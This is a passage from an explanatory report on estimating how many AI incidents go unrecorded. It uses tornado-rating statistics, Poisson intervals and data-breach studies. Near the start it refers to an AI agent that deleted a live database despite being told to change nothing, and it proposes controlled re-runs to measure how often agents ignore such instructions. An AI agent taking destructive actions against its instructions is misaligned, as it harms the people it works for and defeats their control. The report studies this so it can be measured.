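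Several sources of evidence could partly replace radar. System logs may record which commands an agent ran, what permissions it had and which instructions it had received. A thorough investigation, which Masad promised after the Replit deletion, according to NDTV, would also establish why the safeguards failed. Security tests can reveal a hazard before anything has gone wrong, as the researchers' three-minute test of Moltbook's database did.

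The developers hold most of this evidence, but outsiders could learn from controlled re-runs. They could give the same version of an agent a copy of the app with dummy data, repeat the task a few hundred times with and without the instruction to change nothing, and count the deletions. This would show how often the agent ignores the instruction and how much it destroys when it does. Repeating the test with a separate live database would show how much an ordinary access control reduces the danger.

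Re-runs have limits too. The Replit deletion came after nine days of work, and researchers could not recreate that situation without the full history. The company may also have replaced the model by the time they try. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an agent deletes the database in one session out of 10,000, there is a 99% chance that 100 re-runs will produce no deletions, but a service with a million sessions a month would have about 100 deletions a month.

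## Does the mix of mild and severe incidents reveal how many are missing?

The mix of mild and severe incidents can reveal how many are missing only if we know what the complete mix looks like. Meteorologists know roughly what mix of weak and strong tornadoes to expect, so when a country's record contains few weak ones, they suspect that many went unreported. Nobody has such a benchmark for AI incidents. Analysts could instead count only events that are hard to miss, such as deaths, but these are so rare that even a large rise can be due to chance.

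### Estimating the missing weak tornadoes

Brooks and Doswell (2001), in *Some aspects of the international climatology of tornadoes by damage classification*, compared tornado ratings from the United States and eight other countries. In the better records, the number of tornadoes falls by a roughly constant factor from each rating to the next:

N(F + 1) = R × N(F), or log N(F) = log N(0) + F × log R

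N(F) is the number of tornadoes with rating F, and R is the number at one rating divided by the number at the rating below. The second form describes a straight line, so statisticians call the pattern log-linear. R is about 0.36 where supercells produce most tornadoes, as in the central United States. It is about 0.10 in places such as Florida, where many tornadoes form over water and move ashore. About one tornado in 70 is violent (F4 or F5) when R is 0.36, compared with about one in 7,000 when R is 0.10.

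The American record moved towards this pattern as people reported more weak tornadoes. F0 reports rose from about seven a year in the 1920s to about 700 in the 1990s, while F3 reports varied between 20 and 60 a year with no long-term increase.

*Tornado Reports by Damage Class*, a web page by Brooks at the National Severe Storms Laboratory, uses this pattern to estimate how many tornadoes are missing from the record. Brooks assumes that the record of F3 to F5 tornadoes is reasonably complete and extends the line back to F0, using a national ratio of about 0.27. This gives an estimate of 1,600 to 2,200 tornadoes a year in the United States.

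The counts that Edwards and colleagues give for 2007 to 2018 make a convenient example:

| Rating | Recorded tornadoes | As a share of the rating below |
|---|---|---|
| EF0 | 8,018 | |
| EF1 | 4,791 | 60% |
| EF2 | 1,327 | 28% |
| EF3 | 365 | 28% |
| EF4 | 89 | 24% |
| EF5 | 12 | 13% |

EF2 and EF3 each have about 27.6% as many tornadoes as the rating below. If EF0 followed the same pattern, the 4,791 EF1 tornadoes would imply about 17,400 EF0 tornadoes (4,791 ÷ 0.276). The record has 8,018, so more than half of the EF0 tornadoes appear to be missing. Adding them brings the total to about 2,000 tornadoes a year.

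The French record has more F2 tornadoes than weaker F0 or F1 ones, which is a strong sign that weak tornadoes went unreported. Its mix closely resembles the American one before the 1950s, when no official agency collected reports as tornadoes happened. American reports have since increased sevenfold, so Brooks and Doswell estimate that only about 15% of French tornadoes are reported, and that about 20 occur each year rather than the three recorded. If 0.5% to 1% of these are violent, as in the United States, France should have a violent tornado every 5 to 10 years. It recorded four in the 33 years to 1999, which is consistent with that estimate but also with a true average anywhere from one every 3 years to one every 30.

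For the UK, Brooks and Doswell started from 33 reported tornadoes a year, assumed that people report 65% to 80% of all tornadoes, and used the ratio of 0.10. They estimate one violent tornado every 250 to 300 years, though direct calculation from the same figures gives about 200 to 245. The estimate depends heavily on the ratio. British F3 reports are less than 3% as common as F2 reports. If F3 tornadoes were 3% as common as F2, and F4 tornadoes 3% as common as F3, violent tornadoes would be about 11 times rarer than if both ratios were 10%.

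More recent European data support the general claim that many tornadoes were missing from the records. *A Climatology of Tornadoes in Europe* (Groenemeijer and Kühne, 2014) attributes a strong rise in reports between 1995 and 2006 to greater efforts to collect them.

### Why a normal-looking mix can be misleading

The method can only detect a shortage of weak tornadoes relative to strong ones. If a country misses the same share of tornadoes at every rating, its mix of ratings looks normal. Brooks and Doswell report that South Africa's Eastern Cape recorded five tornadoes between 1905 and 1995, then ten in the rest of a single season after two well-publicised tornadoes elsewhere in the country.

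Underrating causes a different error, because it makes weak tornadoes look more common and strong ones rarer. Suppose the true ratio is 0.36 and surveyors rate half of all tornadoes above F0 one category too low:

| Rating | True number | Recorded, if people report every tornado | Recorded, if people miss half of the true F0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 1,000 | 1,180 | 680 |
| F1 | 360 | 245 | 245 |
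| F2 | 130 | 88 | 88 |
| F3 | 47 | 32 | 32 |

When people report every tornado, the record has only 21% as many F1s as F0s. An analyst who expected 36% might conclude that the region has unusually many weak tornadoes. When people miss half of the F0s, the two errors cancel and each rating has 36% as many tornadoes as the rating below it, so the record looks complete even though 500 tornadoes are missing.

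A change in rating practice can also create a false trend. The calculation above gives about 1,500 American tornadoes a year for 1995 to 2006 and 2,000 for 2007 to 2018. The estimate rises by a third, although the number of recorded tornadoes hardly changed. The likely reason is that raters gave fewer 0s and more 1s under the Enhanced Fujita scale.

The record is probably also missing more than a few strong tornadoes. Potvin and colleagues estimate that it undercounts them even more than it undercounts F0s, so an extrapolation from the recorded strong tornadoes would start too low. Brooks's lower figure of 1,600 a year for the whole country is barely above the 1,544 that Potvin and colleagues estimated for the central region alone.

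The pattern may not even be a straight line. Feuerstein, Dotzek and Grieser, in *Assessing a Tornado Climatology from Global Tornado Intensity Distributions*, found that in regions where supercells dominate, F2 tornadoes are 47% as common as F1s, F3s are 32% as common as F2s, and F4s are 23% as common as F3s. They replaced the line with a curve called a Weibull distribution and added a separate factor for detection:

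N(F) = N₀ × p(F) × d(F)

p(F) = (c/b) × ((F + 2)/b)^(c−1) × e^(−((F + 2)/b)^c)

N₀ is the true total, p(F) is the true mix and d(F) is the share of tornadoes that people detect and rate correctly. The numbers b and c set the width and shape of the curve, which starts at F = −2 because Fujita's formula gives a wind speed of zero there. The team fitted the model to five decades of American data. They assumed the true mix stayed the same throughout, so any change in the recorded mix had to come from changes in detection.

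They estimate that about half of F0 and F1 tornadoes in the 1990s went unrecorded. Their curve implies about 28,400 tornadoes of F0 strength or more in that decade, give or take 6,000, while the record has 12,139. Brooks's straight line gives 16,000 to 22,000 per decade. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, and researchers can't use the recorded counts of weak tornadoes to choose one, because those are the counts they are trying to correct.

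### Is there a steady ratio for AI incidents?

No published study appears to have found a steady ratio between severity levels for AI incidents, but a small set of early ratings seems to show one. In the CSET ratings on the AI Incident Database, annotators graded 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and six severe. If each level had exactly half as many incidents as the next milder level, there would be 48 negligible, 24 minor and 12 moderate incidents for the six severe ones, close to the actual counts.

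By the tornado method, this would mean that the database had missed hardly any minor or negligible incidents, which is not credible given how few small AI failures reach the news. The same counts could arise if the reporting rate were 100% for severe incidents, 10% for moderate, 1% for minor and 0.1% for negligible ones, in which case the true numbers would be 6, 120, 1,900 and 46,000. Whenever the reporting rate changes by a constant factor from one severity level to the next, log-linear true counts produce recorded counts that are also log-linear but have the wrong ratio between levels.

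AI severity levels also depend partly on how they are worded, and moving the boundary between two levels changes the ratio of incidents in them. Financial loss is the most promising category because the middle levels of the MIT scale each span a factor of 100 in dollars. If the number of losses above any amount falls by a constant factor each time the amount grows 100-fold, the ratio of incidents between neighboring levels would stay the same across these levels. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI incidents.

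The existing ratings are not precise enough for such a test. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, of which 1,166 were rated level 1 for direct financial harm and ten were rated level 5. Level 1 includes incidents with no financial harm, so the 1,166 are not all small losses. The ten at level 5 also look doubtful, because each would have cost at least $100 billion under the definitions that MIT FutureTech gave to experts. Either the tracker uses lower thresholds or its language model rated these incidents far too high.

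A better starting point would be a mandatory record that covers both minor and serious events, such as California's collision reports. Researchers could calculate the ratio of minor collisions to collisions with an injury, then use it to estimate how many minor collisions a news database has missed. The ratio would apply only to similar vehicles on similar roads, and a software update that prevented scrapes but not serious crashes would change it.

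### What a growing share of severe incidents means

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in more than one category of harm has grown every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. It also shows a sharp rise in 2024 in high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk. The initiative's *Harm Severity* reports fewer "negligible" ratings for toxic and malicious content in each of the past seven years.

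A rise in the severe share can have very different causes. With invented numbers:

| | Mild | Severe | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| This year, if twice as many severe incidents happen | 80 | 40 | 33% |
| This year, if journalists ignore half of the mild ones | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| This year, if raters move a sixth of the mild ones up | 67 | 33 | 33% |

The share alone cannot distinguish these cases, but the underlying counts help. If journalists had only lost interest in mild incidents, the number of severe ones would have stayed the same. The number of severe incidents in the tracker almost doubled in a year, so a drop in mild reports cannot be the whole explanation. Growing use of AI, more searching by editors and higher severity ratings are all still possible explanations.

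The trend for toxic content is probably due in large part to the changing mix of incidents. A self-driving car crash counts as "negligible" in this category because it involves no toxic content. The database has shifted towards generated video, voice and images since 2022, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative also finds that a rising proportion of incidents are intentional. As deepfakes make up more of the database and car crashes make up less, the share of "negligible" ratings falls even if deepfakes are no worse than before.

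Analysts could remove this effect by following one kind of incident at a time, such as voice-cloning fraud, and leaving out cases without the relevant type of harm. Even then, a rise in the average loss could mean that newspapers have stopped reporting small frauds.

### Counting only deaths and court cases

Meteorologists often leave out the weakest tornadoes when they study trends, because these make up most of the record and their counts are the most affected by changes in reporting. The equivalent for AI would be to count only incidents that are hard to miss, such as deaths or harms documented in court. Raters are also more likely to agree on whether someone died than on whether distress was moderate or severe.

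The drawback is that the numbers are small. Suppose a database records five deaths in one year and nine in the next, an increase of 80%. If deaths occur independently, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the 95% intervals for the underlying yearly averages are:

| Recorded deaths | Lowest plausible average | Highest plausible average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 17.1 |

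The lowest plausible average gives a 2.5% chance of recording at least that many deaths, and the highest gives a 2.5% chance of recording at most that many. The intervals overlap widely. Comparing the two years directly is just as inconclusive, because the underlying average could have fallen by almost half or risen nearly sevenfold. Two years with the same average would differ at least this much about 42% of the time. To be reasonably sure that an 80% increase was real, analysts would need roughly 20 deaths in the first year and 36 in the second.

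The AIID's individual cases of chatbot-related suicide or self-harm rose from two in 2024 to six in 2025, but by the same calculation, the change in the underlying number of recorded cases could have been anything from a halving to a thirtyfold increase. Combining several years would narrow this range but would also mix different versions of the same chatbot. If one faulty product causes several deaths, those deaths are not independent, so the true uncertainty is even larger.

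People rarely overlook a death, but they can easily overlook AI's role in it. After a suicide, relatives may never see the person's conversations with a chatbot. If a hospital's software wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies, the death certificate will list the illness, not the software error. As lawyers and families learn to ask about AI, they will find more of these cases, so the recorded number of AI-related deaths could rise even if the actual number does not.

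Court cases leave a written record, but they depend on someone having the money and evidence to sue. A judgment may come years after the harm, and many disputes end in a private settlement. Courts also record some fairly minor failures. For example, a judge who finds invented citations in a filing may describe them in an order, which makes them easy to count. Such failures can be useful for measuring trends, because reliable reporting matters more than severity for that purpose, and they are common enough to give larger numbers.

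### A precedent from data breaches

Computer security researchers faced a similar question when the press reported ever larger data breaches. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest asked in *Hype and heavy tails* (2016) whether breaches had really become bigger or more frequent. They used a public list of 4,571 American breaches that became public between 2005 and September 2015, and analysed the 2,253 for which it gave the number of exposed records.

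They modelled the number of breaches per day with a negative binomial distribution, the same type that Potvin and colleagues used for tornadoes. For attacks, they modelled the number of exposed records with a lognormal distribution. For accidents, such as lost laptops, they used a version with more very large breaches. The centre of each distribution could change over time:

centre at time t = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t² + …

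For the daily number of breaches, the formula gives the logarithm of the average. The team compared models with different numbers of terms, using a score that penalises each extra term. In every case the best model had only the constant term, b₀, which means neither the size nor the frequency of breaches showed a trend. The median attack exposed 3,141 records and the median accident 383.

They repeated the analysis for breaches of at least 500,000 records, which the press was likely to cover widely, and found no significant trend in either the 93 attacks or the 121 accidents. This uses the same idea as counting only deaths, but with far more cases than AI databases can offer.

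The apparent surges came largely from a few enormous breaches that account for most of the exposed records, the "heavy tail" of the size distribution. One security company had reported a 493% increase in exposed records from 2012 to 2013, but its figure included a breach first put at 200 million records and later reduced to 3.1 million. After that correction, the increase was 282%. In simulations with no underlying trend, a jump of that size occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons. The team also report that a 62% jump in the number of breaches is fairly common in their simulations, but this is hard to reconcile with their fitted rates, which imply about 206 breaches a year, usually between 170 and 240.

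Reporting bias could still hide a real trend. The team cite informal surveys in which 60% to 89% of security incidents went unreported. By January 2015, 48 states had laws requiring companies to disclose breaches. If such laws made reporting more complete over the decade, a flat count would mean the true number had fallen. The score also favours simple models, so a small trend could have gone undetected.

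Later research also found that breach sizes have a heavy tail, but its findings on frequency are less reassuring. Xu and colleagues (2018) found that hacking breaches became more frequent from 2005 to 2017, but not more damaging. Their study covered only hacking and included two more years of data than the earlier one, so the two studies could both be right about the breaches they examined.

The number of people harmed by AI probably has a heavy tail too. In Mengesha and colleagues' chatbot data, almost all of the estimated cases for 2025 came from two of the 12 entries. The total number of people harmed is therefore likely to vary widely from year to year even if nothing about AI has changed, and the median number per incident would be a steadier measure.
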